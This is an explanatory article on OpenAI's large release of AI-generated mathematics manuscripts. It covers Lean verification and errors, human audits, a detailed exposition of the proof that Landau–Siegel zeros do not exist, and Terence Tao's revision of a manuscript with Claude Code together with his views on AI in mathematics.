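Someone also has to run the check. Lean lets an author skip a step by writing "sorry" in its place, or add new axioms, so a proper check confirms that the finished proof contains no such gaps and uses only the standard axioms. The computer must also be powerful enough. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's machine ran out of memory. The check succeeded on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. By 12 November nobody had systematically run such checks on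 OpenAI's release, though the Xena post's author had no reason to expect failures.

### The gap between the proof and the paper

A Lean proof can use a different argument from the paper it accompanies. On 5 December, OpenAI added six manuscripts about the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture to its repository. The conjecture is that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is also the standard sphere in the smooth sense. It is false, and Lean has accepted a proof that an exception, called an exotic sphere, exists.

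GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the lead manuscript and the Lean proof use different methods. The manuscript uses Khovanov homology, a tool from knot theory, to distinguish its spheres from the standard one. The Lean proof uses a "nonabelian monopole count", which comes from the mathematics of particle physics. The Lean proof therefore shows that the conjecture is false, but it doesn't check the lead manuscript's argument or the manuscripts' further claim that there are infinitely many exotic four-spheres.

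The main problem with the Unique Games manuscript is its writing. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards the conjecture for many years. On the night of the release, she sent her first impressions to her husband, Scott Aaronson, who quoted them on his blog. She found the paper "impossible to read" without help from AI. She said that it mentioned earlier work without explaining how that work could apply despite known obstacles, and that its citations were often irrelevant.

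The proof centres on a "noise gadget", and a reader needs to know two facts about it. Honest answers must almost always pass its test (completeness), and dishonest ones must almost always fail (soundness). Moshkovitz asked GPT-6 Astra to state both facts clearly, and it had to assemble the statements from claims scattered throughout the paper. She still found the ideas worth learning and suspected that a more natural proof might exist.

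Her two complaints come from one evening's reading rather than a referee's review, but Nellore and colleagues made the same complaints about the collection in general when they set up oai-math-revised. OpenAI itself had promised better citations and exposition in future releases.

### Errors in the release

None of the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had a Lean proof. Retraction Watch shows that one of them was *Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds*, about a special case of the Hodge conjecture in eight dimensions. A wrong sign is the kind of error that Lean catches, because the next step of the proof then fails.

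Within days OpenAI had also revised 14 manuscripts, according to Liu. That is about 2% of the 722, but the share with mistakes is probably much higher. Liu, a mathematician at Stanford University, works on OSVerify, a checking system in which one AI agent looks for errors and a second tests whether each suspected error is real. Running on GPT-6 Astra, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints that Liu lists. This suggests that the model's own checking missed many mistakes, though they may be anything from a wrong constant to a fatal gap, so the 11 theorems are not necessarily false.

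Liu's notes also show that a clean review by an AI may be weak evidence that a paper is correct. Three leading systems, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, reviewed a number theory paper over 12 rounds and found no error, but OSVerify then found one.

### The audit of ten earlier results

Human checking is best documented for a smaller OpenAI collection, ten results in mathematics and computer science that the company announced on 1 August. An internal model had found the arguments, people had prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model had then written Lean proofs of all ten main results.

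Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 reports on these results from a review project to which they had contributed themselves. They assessed how much each reviewer had checked and whether each objection held up, but did not reconstruct the proofs. They separated confirmed errors from steps that a reviewer could not verify. No confirmed serious error remained in any of the ten main results.

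One apparent error came from the software used to extract text from the PDF for review. The manuscript on quantum parallel repetition, which concerns playing many copies of a game at once, had a condition involving the probability of losing, and it used the symbol for winning with a bar over it to mean losing. The software dropped the bar, so the condition appeared to be about winning, which made it wrong. The reviewers withdrew their objection after looking at the typeset page.

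The most serious remaining doubt concerned Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which gives the largest possible volume of a convex shape whose centre of mass is its only interior point with whole-number coordinates. (In the plane, the largest area is 4.5.) One reviewer asked for minor revisions. Another asked for major ones because several analytic steps were too compressed to verify. Neither found an error, and there is also a Lean proof, so the doubt is mainly about the written argument.

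Later work supported some results more strongly than the reports did. One of OpenAI's theorems concerns the closest vector problem, which is to find the point of an n-dimensional grid nearest to a given target. The theorem shows that it is hard even to find a point at most n^(1/400) times as far from the target as the nearest one. When n is one million, that factor is only about 1.04. Another researcher, Song, soon proved hardness for factors up to nearly n^(1/8), or about 5.6 for the same n. If the two theorems use the same definitions and assumptions, Song's implies OpenAI's.

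Later work only partly supported another result. Connes's rigidity conjecture says, roughly, that one can recover certain infinite groups from algebras built out of them. OpenAI's model constructed an infinite family of different groups with the same algebra. Zhou, working independently and with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, found a pair of such groups, which is enough to disprove the conjecture but not to confirm the stronger result.

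The favourable audit is only weak evidence about the October release, because all ten August results had Lean proofs and people had prepared the manuscripts. The October collection is also far larger. The reviewers wrote almost two reports for each August result, and at that rate the 372 families would need about 670 reports.

### A survey of the new methods

Xie surveyed 38 families of manuscripts to find ideas that mathematicians could use elsewhere. An AI system read each family, usually picked out up to three possibly new devices, followed them through the proof and searched the literature for earlier versions. It then graded each device as new, a new combination of known tools, an incremental change or unclear. In a second stage, Xie checked the reported theorems against the manuscripts and corrected some of the reports. Xie ran none of the Lean proofs and did not verify whole arguments,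 so the survey is mainly a guide for readers.

Several proofs do not construct an object that one might expect them to. One example is in the manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers, the question of whether an algorithm can decide if a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole numbers. One could try to extend that result to fractions by finding a polynomial description of the whole numbers inside the fractions, but the manuscript does not construct one.

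The manuscript instead assumes that an algorithm for fractions exists and uses it to decide whether any given equation has a whole-number solution. One procedure tries whole numbers one after another. A second procedure, running alongside it, uses the assumed algorithm to carry out a sequence of tests on fractions. If there is a whole-number solution, the first procedure finds it. If there is none, one of the tests eventually fails, which shows that no solution exists. Together they would solve the whole-number problem, which is impossible, so the assumed algorithm cannot exist. Xie graded the idea as new. The manuscript had no Lean proof when Xie checked, so confirming that it was correct depended on people following the details.

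Another proof, which does have a Lean version, concerns the time needed to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers. The method taught in school takes about n³ steps. The manuscript proves that any exponent above 9/4 is enough. For n = 10,000, and ignoring constants, that would reduce a trillion steps to about a billion. The proof uses a theory by Volker Strassen to turn the question into one about bounding certain numerical quantities, but it does not give a multiplication algorithm.

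Many other arguments apply a known theorem in an unexpected field. For example, the manuscript on Thompson's group F, a much-studied infinite group, applies a 1983 theorem about maps without approximate fixed points. Xie found no new theory on the scale of perfectoid spaces, a framework that has changed number theory since 2012.

The survey also lists "rediscovery without citation" as a recurring pattern, in which some manuscripts use existing ideas without crediting them. This agrees with what Moshkovitz and the volunteers reported about citations. The central device in the Unique Games proof is new, according to both the AI reading and Moshkovitz, who called it "alien craziness".

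Xie then tried to reuse one of the devices. A manuscript in family 112 proves that a certain function needs very large circuits if the circuits have only three layers of AND and OR gates. Xie took a lemma from it and derived a lower bound for every fixed number of layers, to appear in a separate paper. For D layers, the number of gates is at least

2^(c · (n log n / log log n)^(1/(D−1))),

where n is the length of the input and c is a positive constant that depends on D. A lemma that works outside the manuscript it came from is useful to mathematicians even if they never read the rest of that manuscript.

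### Simon's problems in the release

The release includes at least one of Barry Simon's 15 problems from 2000. Family 263 is about Problem 9, the ionization conjecture, which concerns how many electrons a nucleus can hold. A nucleus with charge Z holds Z electrons in a neutral atom, and experiments suggest it can bind at most one or two more. The conjecture is that the number of extra electrons stays below some fixed number however large Z becomes. In 1984 Elliott Lieb proved that the total number of electrons is always less than 2Z + 1. For hydrogen this gives the correct maximum of two, but for uranium, with Z = 92, it allows as many as 184.

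Becker and Yang described their problem as among "the few" that OpenAI had left untouched, which implies that the company's models had also worked on others from the list.

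## What the manuscript on Landau–Siegel zeros proves

In the manuscript that Tao revised, OpenAI's model proved that certain functions in number theory have no zeros just below 1. Nobody had ever found such a zero, but for about ninety years nobody could rule one out, and many theorems about prime numbers had to allow for the possibility.

### Characters, L-functions and the zeros

A Dirichlet character modulo q is a function χ on the whole numbers that repeats with period q, is nonzero exactly at the numbers that share no factor with q, and satisfies χ(mn) = χ(m)χ(n). Bao and Vo give this textbook definition in *On Siegel Exceptional Zeros and Siegel's Theorem*. A real character takes only the values 1, −1 and 0. For example, one real character modulo 4 takes the value 1 at 1, 5, 9, …, the value −1 at 3, 7, 11, …, and the value 0 at the even numbers.

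The L-function of χ is

L(s, χ) = Σ χ(n)/n^s = ∏ (1 − χ(p)/p^s)^(−1),

where the sum runs over the positive whole numbers n and the product over the primes p. For the character modulo 4, L(1, χ) = 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + … = π/4. The product shows how the value depends on the primes. At s = 1, each prime with χ(p) = −1 multiplies it by p/(p+1), which makes it smaller, and each prime with χ(p) = 1 multiplies it by p/(p−1).

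L(1, χ) is never zero for a real character with both signs among its values. A Landau–Siegel zero is a real number β slightly below 1 with L(β, χ) = 0. "Slightly" means that β > 1 − c/log q for some small constant c. With c = 0.01 and q = 10¹⁰, β would have to lie above 0.9995. To prove that there are no such zeros is to find one positive c that works for every q. (The theorems concern primitive characters, those that do not come from a smaller modulus.)

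### What a zero would do to the primes

Apart from the few primes that divide q, the primes spread evenly in the long run over the remainders that share no factor with q. There are φ(q) of these. If one gives each prime p the weight log p, the total weight up to x of the primes with remainder a should be about x/φ(q). A Landau–Siegel zero would change this to roughly

(x/φ(q)) · (1 − χ(a) x^(β−1)/β).

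If 1 − β = 0.001/log q and x = q¹⁰, then x^(β−1) is e^(−0.01), or about 0.99. Among the primes up to x, each remainder with χ(a) = 1 would have about 1% of an equal share, and each with χ(a) = −1 would have almost twice an equal share. The imbalance would start to fade only around x = q¹⁰⁰⁰.

In 1935 Carl Ludwig Siegel proved that, for every ε > 0, there is a positive constant c(ε) with 1 − β ≥ c(ε)/q^ε. This bound keeps the zero β away from 1, but the proof gives no way to compute c(ε), even in principle.

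### The tenth discriminant

Among the numbers a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers, 6 factorises both as 2 · 3 and as (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these factors splits any further. The class number measures how far a number system is from having unique factorisation. It is 2 here and 1 where factorisation is unique. Gauss knew nine values of d for which the system belonging to √−d has class number 1:

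1, 2, 3, 7, 11, 19, 43, 67 and 163.

He believed the list was complete. The question of whether a tenth exists is called the tenth discriminant problem. Tao's *An experimental AI-math challenge* (2026) recounts its history.

Each of these systems has a real character χ. For odd primes p that do not divide d, χ(p) is 1 if −d leaves the same remainder as some square when divided by p, and −1 otherwise. When the class number is 1, Dirichlet's class number formula gives L(1, χ) = π/√d for every odd d on the list that is larger than 3. For d = 163, this is about 0.246.

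The value is low because χ(p) = −1 for all twelve primes from 2 to 37. Their factors p/(p+1) multiply to 0.243, and the larger primes barely change that product. For the same reason, Euler's formula n² + n + 41 yields a prime for every n from 0 to 39.

A tenth d would have to be much larger, so L(1, χ) would be much smaller. For d around 10¹², it would be about 0.000003. An L-function that is so close to zero at s = 1 reaches zero just to the left of it, at a distance of order 1/√d. A large tenth discriminant would therefore produce a Landau–Siegel zero. (The number 163 is too small for this to happen.)

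### Why one zero repels others

Suppose there were two such characters, χ₁ and χ₂, each equal to −1 at almost all small primes. Their product χ₁χ₂ is also a real character, and it would equal 1 at almost all small primes. Its L-function would resemble the Riemann zeta function ζ(s) = Σ 1/n^s, which is infinite at s = 1. But the L-function of χ₁χ₂ is finite at s = 1, where it is at most a constant multiple of the logarithm of the character's modulus. The two zeros therefore cannot both be very close to 1.

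Heilbronn and Linfoot used this repulsion in 1934 to prove that Gauss's list lacks at most one number. They could not give an upper bound for any missing number, because their argument rules out a second exceptional character only if a first exists.

Siegel's proof has the same weakness. If no real character has a zero within a certain distance of 1, the bound follows directly. Otherwise, the proof uses such a zero of one character to repel the zeros of all the others, and the constant depends on that character's modulus. Nobody knew which case was true, so nobody could calculate the constant.

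Kurt Heegner solved the tenth discriminant problem in 1952 by a different method and showed that Gauss's list is complete. In 1976, Dorian Goldfeld found the first computable version of Siegel's bound strong enough for this problem. Under his bound, a tenth d could be at most e^7000, a number with 3,041 digits. Joseph Oesterlé later lowered the limit to e^55, or about 8 × 10²³.

### Two manuscripts that exclude the zeros

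Two texts in the OpenAI release exclude Landau–Siegel zeros. One is nine pages long, has the title *Uniform exclusion of Landau–Siegel zeros* and is dated 1 October. It proves that there is a constant c > 0 such that

(1 − β) log q ≥ c

for every primitive real character χ of modulus q and every real zero β of L(s, χ) between 0 and 1.

The other text, which Xie lists under family 003, proves a quasi-Riemann hypothesis, namely that neither ζ(s) nor any Dirichlet L-function has a zero with real part greater than 7/8. This is much stronger than the nine-page paper's result. Guo (2026) points out in *An explicit elementary proof of no Landau–Siegel zeros* that the 7/8 bound makes 1 − β at least 1/8 for every q, whereas the nine-page paper only makes it at least c/log q.

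The two papers use unrelated methods. The quasi-Riemann paper starts from sums of the Möbius function, which records whether a number has an even or odd number of prime factors. According to Xie's summary, it uses the symmetries of cubic Gauss sums, a kind of finite trigonometric sum, to turn the Möbius sums into quadratic sums whose average size was already known. The nine-page paper uses a large determinant and one classical inequality about L-functions.

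Tao's draft was on Landau–Siegel zeros, so it was presumably the nine-page paper. His blog post of 19 October, *A sketch of the proof of non-existence of Siegel zeroes*, also covers its argument. In his challenge the next day, Tao named the quasi-Riemann hypothesis and the argument in his sketch as two ways to exclude the zeros. Guo refers readers to the sketch for the "polynomial-method framework", in which one studies a set of points through the polynomials that vanish on it.

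### A zero would bias the primes

Banks (2026) wrote out the nine-page argument in full in *On the OpenAI proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist*. The argument assumes that δ = (1 − β) log q is tiny and derives a contradiction by estimating the size of a whole number in two ways.

The zero matters only at the start. The function ζ(s) is infinite at s = 1, while L(s, χ) is zero very close by, so the two nearly cancel in the product ζ(s)L(s, χ). This is possible only if few primes have χ(p) = 1. In Banks's version, the sum of (log p)/p over the primes up to X with χ(p) = 1 is at most

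0.996 · δ (log X)²/log q + 1.121 · log q.

The same sum over all primes up to X is about log X. For X = q¹⁰⁰ and δ = 0.0001, the primes with χ(p) = 1 contribute at most 2.1 log q to a total of about 100 log q. Primes with χ(p) = −1 therefore contribute nearly 98% of the total.

### What the biased primes have in common

Let √d be the square root that belongs to χ, as √−163 does in the example above, and let p be an odd prime with χ(p) = −1. For all whole numbers u and v,

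(u + v√d)^p ≡ u − v√d (mod p),

which means that the difference between the two sides is p times a number of the same kind. Take d = −1 and p = 3. Then (1 + 2i)³ = −11 − 2i, which differs from 1 − 2i by −12, a multiple of 3.

So for each of these primes p, raising to the pth power has the same effect modulo p as changing the sign of √d. If nearly all primes behave this way, a single expression can be divisible by a great many of them.

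OpenAI's model also brought in √2. It considered the numbers

θ = n₁ + n₂√d + n₃√2 + n₄√(2d),

where each coefficient runs from 0 to N − 1, which gives N⁴ numbers. Let σ(θ) be the result of changing the sign of √d, and σ'(θ) the result of changing the signs of both √d and √2. If χ(p) = −1, then θ^p is congruent modulo p to one of these two, depending on whether 2 leaves the same remainder as a square on division by p.

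### The determinant

One now makes a square table with a column for each of the N⁴ numbers θ. Each row contains the values of a product

θ^a · σ(θ)^b · σ'(θ)^c

for some choice of exponents a, b and c. If the exponents go up to about M, there are roughly M³ such products, so M = N^(4/3) should provide enough rows. Banks proves that exponents of this order do suffice, for every d, to make the determinant Δ of the table nonzero. One can also choose the rows so that the total of all the exponents b and c is at most 1/12 of the total of the exponents a, which is called S here.

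The size of the entries limits the size of Δ. Each θ is at most 8N√q, and N is a large power of q, so log N is much larger than log √q. The logarithm of |Δ|, averaged over the four versions of Δ that come from changing the signs of √d and √2, is therefore at most about

(13/12) · S · log N = (13/12) · (3/4) · S · log M = (13/16) · S · log M.

Divisibility makes Δ large. In a row with a factor θ^p, one can subtract an earlier row in which σ(θ) or σ'(θ) replaces θ^p. This does not change the determinant, but it makes every entry in the row divisible by p. A small table with the rows θ³ and σ(θ), evaluated at θ = 1 + 2i and θ = 2 + i, shows the effect for p = 3:

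| | θ = 1 + 2i | θ = 2 + i |
|---|---|---|
| θ³ | −11 − 2i | 2 + 11i |
| σ(θ) | 1 − 2i | 2 − i |
| θ³ − σ(θ) | −12 | 12i |

The determinant of the first two rows is −48, which is divisible by 3.

For every prime p up to M with χ(p) = −1, apart from a few small ones, a row with exponent a contributes about a/p factors of p, and all the rows together contribute about S/p. The logarithm of |Δ|, averaged as before, must therefore be at least about S times the sum of (log p)/p over these primes. If they account for nearly all of the same sum taken over every prime up to M, this lower bound is nearly S · log M, which contradicts the upper limit of (13/16) · S · log M. Hence δ cannot be too small, as the theorem states.

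The argument would fail without √2. With √d alone there are N² numbers and two factors, θ and σ(θ), so the exponents have to go up to about N. The size limit would then exceed S · log N, leaving no contradiction. Adding √2 gives numbers with four free coefficients but only three factors in the products, because no prime with χ(p) = −1 requires changing the sign of √2 alone. These counts give the ratio 3/4 in the calculation.

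*A simpler proof that there are no Landau–Siegel zeros* (Kerr, 2026) is only five pages long. Kerr, who had ChatGPT's help, replaces the determinant with a counting argument. There are more polynomials with moderately sized coefficients than possible lists of their values modulo a certain product of prime powers, so two different polynomials must have the same list. Their difference is then exactly zero at all N⁴ points. But David Masser proved in 1981 that such a polynomial must have degree at least ((N−1)/3)^(4/3), and Kerr's polynomials have at most half that degree.

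### How large the constant is

OpenAI's manuscript proves that c exists but gives no value for it. By 11 October Banks had obtained c = 0.003 for q ≥ 10¹⁰. For smaller q, Banks relied on Lu, Zaman and Zhao's *Numerical Computations Concerning Landau-Siegel Zeros* (2026), which excludes every real zero at or above 1 − 1/(5 log q). Banks had used Claude to produce a first report on the manuscript and an expanded draft, then checked and rewrote the argument line by line. Guo improved the constant to 0.01 for every q ≥ 3, without using any computation of zeros.

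These constants would still permit a large bias. If (1 − β) log q is 0.01, the factor x^(β−1) is 0.90 at x = q¹⁰, so some remainders could have about nine-tenths fewer primes than expected. If (1 − β) log q were 1, the factor at the same x would be 0.00005.

*Consequences of "No Siegel zeros"* (Granville, 2026) nearly reaches that value, showing that any constant below 1 works once q is large enough. The proof builds on work by Ben Green, Paul Pollack and others, and does not need √2. It uses polynomials that must vanish to a high order at numbers of the form u + v√d, which has a similar effect to adding more points.

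Granville also proves directly that the two kinds of prime are balanced, without assuming that any zero exists. For a character with discriminant d, the sum of (log p)/p over the primes up to x with χ(p) = −1 is at most

½ log x + ¼ log |d| + log log x + O(1),

where O(1) stands for a bounded error. For the primes with χ(p) = 1, an old idea of Atle Selberg gives ½ log x + ½ log |d| + O(1). At x = |d|¹⁰⁰, for a large |d|, neither kind can have much more than half of the total weight.

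The theorem also gives a stronger computable lower bound for class numbers. Granville's lower bound for L(1, χ) is about 1/(5 log |d|), so the class number of ℚ(√−d) is at least about √d/(5π log d). For d near 10¹², this is about 2,300, ignoring the error term. The earlier computable bounds, by Goldfeld and by Gross and Zagier, grow only about as fast as log d, which is about 28 for this d. *Landau-Siegel zeros over a base field and effective Brauer-Siegel* (2026) extends the argument to larger number systems.

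Another consequence is a simpler proof of Linnik's theorem, which guarantees a prime with any permitted remainder modulo Q below a fixed power of Q. Granville's elementary proof gives the exponent 138 for large Q, which is a weaker bound than the exponent 5 already obtained by a much harder proof.

### Tao's challenge

On 20 October Tao asked people to use an AI tool to find the best upper limit that each of the new proofs, and each simplified version, gives for a tenth discriminant, without using Heegner's method. He wrote that working out explicit constants is "rather tedious for humans" but seemed well suited to AI.

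The answer to the tenth discriminant problem has been known since 1952, so the purpose is to learn about the proofs. If a limit is low enough for a computer to check all the remaining cases, the result is a new solution of Gauss's problem, perhaps one suitable for Lean's library Mathlib. The limits could also be used to compare the different write-ups, and trying to lower them might lead to new ideas.

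Granville's bound shows that this is realistic. For a tenth discriminant d, π/√d would have to be at least about 1/(5 log d), which fails once d exceeds about 25,000. The true limit would be higher, because the bound has an unspecified error term that is not negligible at this size. But computers can easily check numbers a thousand times larger, though nowhere near as large as e^55.

### The Riemann hypothesis

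The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of ζ(s) with real part between 0 and 1 has real part exactly 1/2. By itself it has no bearing on Landau–Siegel zeros, which are zeros of other L-functions. The generalized Riemann hypothesis is the same statement for every Dirichlet L-function, and it implies that any real zero β of these functions is at most 1/2.

Cook (2026), in *Chipping away at the Extended Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that both hypotheses "were proved at the same time". Levent Alpöge of Anthropic generated the proof with an internal AI model, as Tao reported on 20 November in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. OpenAI's theorem on Landau–Siegel zeros is therefore now a special case of a stronger one, seven weeks after the date on the manuscript. So is its quasi-Riemann theorem. For a real character with q = 10¹⁰⁰,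 the results allow the following real zeros:

| Result | Largest possible β |
|---|---|
| Banks, c = 0.003 | 0.999987 |
| Guo, c = 0.01 | 0.999957 |
| Granville, ignoring the bounded error | 0.996 |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | 0.875 |
| Generalized Riemann hypothesis | 0.5 |

The short proof is still useful because people can understand it. When Tao described Alpöge's proof, it was enormous and existed only in Lean. From a very early look, it seemed to rely on the full strength of the modern Langlands programme and arithmetic geometry. Tao expected mathematicians to need some time to digest it. Granville wrote the November paper partly to prepare for teaching analytic number theory the following semester, and a class can work through Kerr's five pages.

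Mathematicians are now working on the extended Riemann hypothesis, which concerns Dedekind zeta functions, the counterparts of ζ(s) for larger number systems. On 12 October, in *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions*, Thorner (2026) proved that these functions have no zeros with real part above 1 − 1/6000. AxiomProver, an AI system, generated the proof and verified it in Lean. Cureton and Thorner then lowered the bound to 31/32.

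Axiom Math's *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026) uses that improved limit to prove the full hypothesis for many of these systems, by extending the method of Alpöge and Claude. That method also bounds a determinant from above and below, but with far more complicated objects. The main terms of the two bounds contradict each other in the nine-page proof but agree in Axiom Math's, where the theorem comes from estimating the remainder, a sum over primes.

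## How Tao revised the manuscript with Claude

Tao revised OpenAI's manuscript in oai-math-revised, the repository that Abhinav Nellore, Johannes Schmitt, Soledad Villar and Rachel Ward set up for improving the papers in the OpenAI release. Banks, Kerr and Granville each wrote a new paper on Landau–Siegel zeros instead.

Other mathematicians agreed that the papers needed work. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, credited them with "some tremendous ideas" but called them "atrociously written". Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, wrote that mathematicians normally expect anyone who proves a theorem to explain what they did, including which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known. If an earlier paper explained an important idea badly, the next one should explain it better. Huiberts also objected that OpenAI had split 372 results into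 719 PDFs, so understanding one result may require several files.

### A repository for revisions

Nellore works at Oregon Health & Science University, Villar at Johns Hopkins and Ward at the University of Texas at Austin. Schmitt is an algebraic geometer. None of them needed to be an expert on all 372 problems, because they planned to let other people write and review the revisions.

OpenAI's own repository was a poor place for this. On 12 October, OpenAI set it to lock the conversation on every new pull request immediately, so that only people with write access could comment. An outsider could still propose a correction to a manuscript, but could not answer questions about it. By then, about 14,000 GitHub users had bookmarked the repository, and it had received two pull requests.

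Contributors to oai-math-revised submit revisions as pull requests, which reviewers can discuss before the new text replaces the old. Nellore and colleagues also set up a website where people can browse the repository without using GitHub.

The founders' appeal for reviewers had to reach experts in many fields, since a number theorist may not be able to review a manuscript on quantum computing. In their notice, they did not set a standard for accepting revisions or tell contributors to disclose their use of AI. Some contributors must have done so anyway, because 36Kr reported that 8 of the 13 revisions made by 25 October were drafted with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

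There were thirteen revisions one day after the notice appeared on Tao's blog, which was a quick start. But even if each dealt with a different manuscript, they covered less than 2% of the collection.

A Mastodon post gives some idea of how much work remained. On 18 October, theHigherGeometer wrote that a big AI company was willing to pay $5 million to get mathematicians to read AI-generated papers, and calculated that this was about $7,000 per paper, enough for roughly seven days of an expert's time. The post does not name the company, but at that rate $5 million would cover about 714 papers, close to the 719 manuscripts in the OpenAI release. At seven working days each, those 719 would take one expert about 23 years.

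### Tao's two pull requests

According to 36Kr, Tao made pull requests 2 and 3. GitHub numbers pull requests in order, so he was one of the first contributors. 36Kr also reported that he drafted the changes with Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, and then checked them. Although 36Kr exaggerated the size of the Association for Human Mathematics, its account of Tao's work is more believable because anyone can look up the pull requests by number.

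Claude Code is meant for writing software, but it also suits mathematical papers because mathematicians write them in LaTeX. A LaTeX file is plain text with commands for formulas, headings and references, and a program turns it into a PDF. A user can tell Claude Code in ordinary English to explain a step more fully or add a reference. The model then edits the file, runs LaTeX and corrects any commands that don't work. It can also prepare the pull request.

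36Kr described two of the changes. One was to the author line. In OpenAI's version the author was

OpenAI

and in Tao's revision it became

OpenAI (with community contributions).

OpenAI still gets credit for the proof in the new line, which now includes a warning that people outside the company have altered the text. Neither Tao nor Claude is named. Readers have to check the repository's history to find out who changed a particular sentence.

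Tao's other change was to add references to Banks, Ben Green of the University of Oxford, and his own work, presumably including the proof sketch he had published on 19 October. Green had found a reformulation that Tao called "particularly elegant". According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, Green obtained it in conversations with OpenAI's Astra model and said that "no human originality is claimed".

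Banks and Green both wrote about the proof after OpenAI released it. Citing them directs readers to clearer accounts but does not credit the older mathematics that the model used, so it does little to fix the missing citations.

### What there was to check

When an AI model rewrites a proof, it can change the mathematics by accident. The manuscript's main theorem states that there is one constant c > 0 such that (1 − β) log q ≥ c for every modulus q. Suppose a model polished this into "for every modulus q, there is a constant c > 0 such that (1 − β) log q ≥ c". Now c may depend on q, which makes the result nearly worthless. Each q has only finitely many real characters, and mathematicians have known since the nineteenth century that none of their L-functions is zero at 1, so some positive c works for any single q.

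Lean would not catch this mistake in the prose, so a reviewer would have to notice that two phrases had changed places. The change is harder to spot when a model has rewritten whole paragraphs, because GitHub then marks nearly every line as new.

Tao was in a good position to notice such a slip because he could compare Claude's draft with a proof he already understood. He had published his own sketch of the argument five days before the founders announced the repository on his blog. A contributor who relied on Claude to explain the manuscript and then to rewrite it would have no independent check. The eight revisions in 36Kr's count could include both kinds of work. The count shows how popular Claude Code was with the first contributors, but it does not measure how well they understood what they submitted.

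It is also unclear how much of the final wording was Claude's. "Drafted with Claude Code" could mean that Tao dictated every change or that he approved a finished text. The difference matters less here than it did for Becker and Yang's theorem, because nobody was claiming a new result.

### Math 2.0

Two weeks earlier, in a public lecture at the California Institute of Technology, Tao had explained what he wanted from AI. He gave the lecture on 9 October, three days after the OpenAI release. He had planned it more than a year before under the title "Machine Assisted Proof", but wrote in *Math 2.0* (2026), the blog post accompanying his slides, that recent events had changed it significantly.

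The slides, also called *Math 2.0* (2026), first describe an era of "proof scarcity", which Tao calls Math 1.0. Solving an open problem was difficult and rare and often took great expertise, and mathematicians built many of their institutions and incentives around this. AI companies then put unusual effort into mathematics because proofs suit machine learning well. Computers can check proofs, no laboratory experiments are needed, and much of the literature is digital. Tao concludes that mathematics is entering an era of "proof abundance", in which people without special expertise can increasingly get a solution by prompting a model.

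He does not think mathematicians will run out of problems. He noted that most problems at the current frontier were still unsolved, even after companies had used huge amounts of computing power on them. OpenAI's results fit this description, since about ten in eleven of the problems it gave its model did not lead to a published result.

Tao's main worry is about what mathematicians are trying to achieve. He thinks solving problems was only ever a visible proxy for more valuable goals that are harder to measure. It was a good proxy while proofs were scarce, because a person who found a difficult proof had nearly always understood something new. A model can now produce a proof that no person understands, so he argues that pursuing solutions alone has become "actively harmful" in the long run.

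In Math 2.0, AI would help sustain the mathematical community and the understanding people need to apply mathematics to the real world. Tao put the idea more briefly in his challenge on the tenth discriminant, where he wrote that AI should "enhance the human understanding of mathematics, rather than substitute for it".

He had been working on this question since before the OpenAI release. His essay *Mathematics in the age of AI* (17 August 2026) is based on his public lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians. In it he assumes that AI will be able to do research-level mathematics and asks what mathematicians' goals should then be. MBI Deep Dives' *From an era of proof scarcity to an era of proof abundance* reports that he went through several formulations in the lecture and settled on the fifth, which is that mathematicians should solve problems, verify the solutions,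 communicate them clearly, and have them "digested, accepted, and incorporated into the definitive theory of the field".

OpenAI's model had solved the problem of Landau–Siegel zeros, and Banks had checked the argument line by line. Tao's revision belongs to the next stage, communicating the proof clearly. His use of Claude here is consistent with his stated aim, because he already understood the proof and was preparing a better text for other people.

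But the same method can work against that aim, because many mathematicians only find out whether they understand a proof when they try to write it down, and a contributor who leaves the writing to Claude may skip that test. A repository could then fill with fluent papers that nobody has fully understood. The best safeguard is a reviewer who knows the subject, so the founders' appeal for reviewers matters at least as much as the choice of tool.

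Tao also lets an AI system maintain the "living summary" of his views on AI that he keeps online. He added the content of the Caltech lecture to it.

### The race for a simpler proof

By early November, Quanta Magazine reported, mathematicians were also competing to find the shortest and simplest proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. Jacob Pescador, Kevin Barreto and Roelof van Dijk used Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to develop Green's version further. Barreto, the Cambridge undergraduate who had recognised the value of Liam Price's Erdős proof, shortened it to three pages. He said the proof became shorter because he had been looking for more elementary methods.

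Kerr, who wrote the five-page proof, told Quanta Magazine, "I generally won't read AI papers directly." He first asks an AI to explain the new ideas, then tries to fill in the details himself, asking the AI questions when he gets stuck. He compared this with asking a human author to explain a paper.

A revised paper has some advantages even if most readers work like Kerr and can get a private explanation that suits what they already know. Its authors do the work once, whereas readers who use Kerr's method each have to repeat it. Reviewers can check the paper for mistakes, which they can't do with private conversations. Mathematicians can also cite a particular page and be sure that others will find the same words there.

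Kerr's method also depends on the reader's expertise. As a number theorist, he can tell when he has filled in a step correctly, which is much harder for a student new to the subject.

Kerr's name is on his paper, so he can list it as a publication, but someone who spends a week on OpenAI's manuscript just becomes part of the "community contributions".

It could help if mathematicians defined what counts as a "motivated explanation" and gave academic credit for good new ones, much as they have done for proofs of open problems. Sanderson (2026), who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, proposed this in *If math is more than proof*, posted on Tao's blog in September, before the OpenAI release. He also thinks it would help people outside mathematics, who may conclude that machines have made mathematicians unnecessary if mathematicians appear to reward only proofs.

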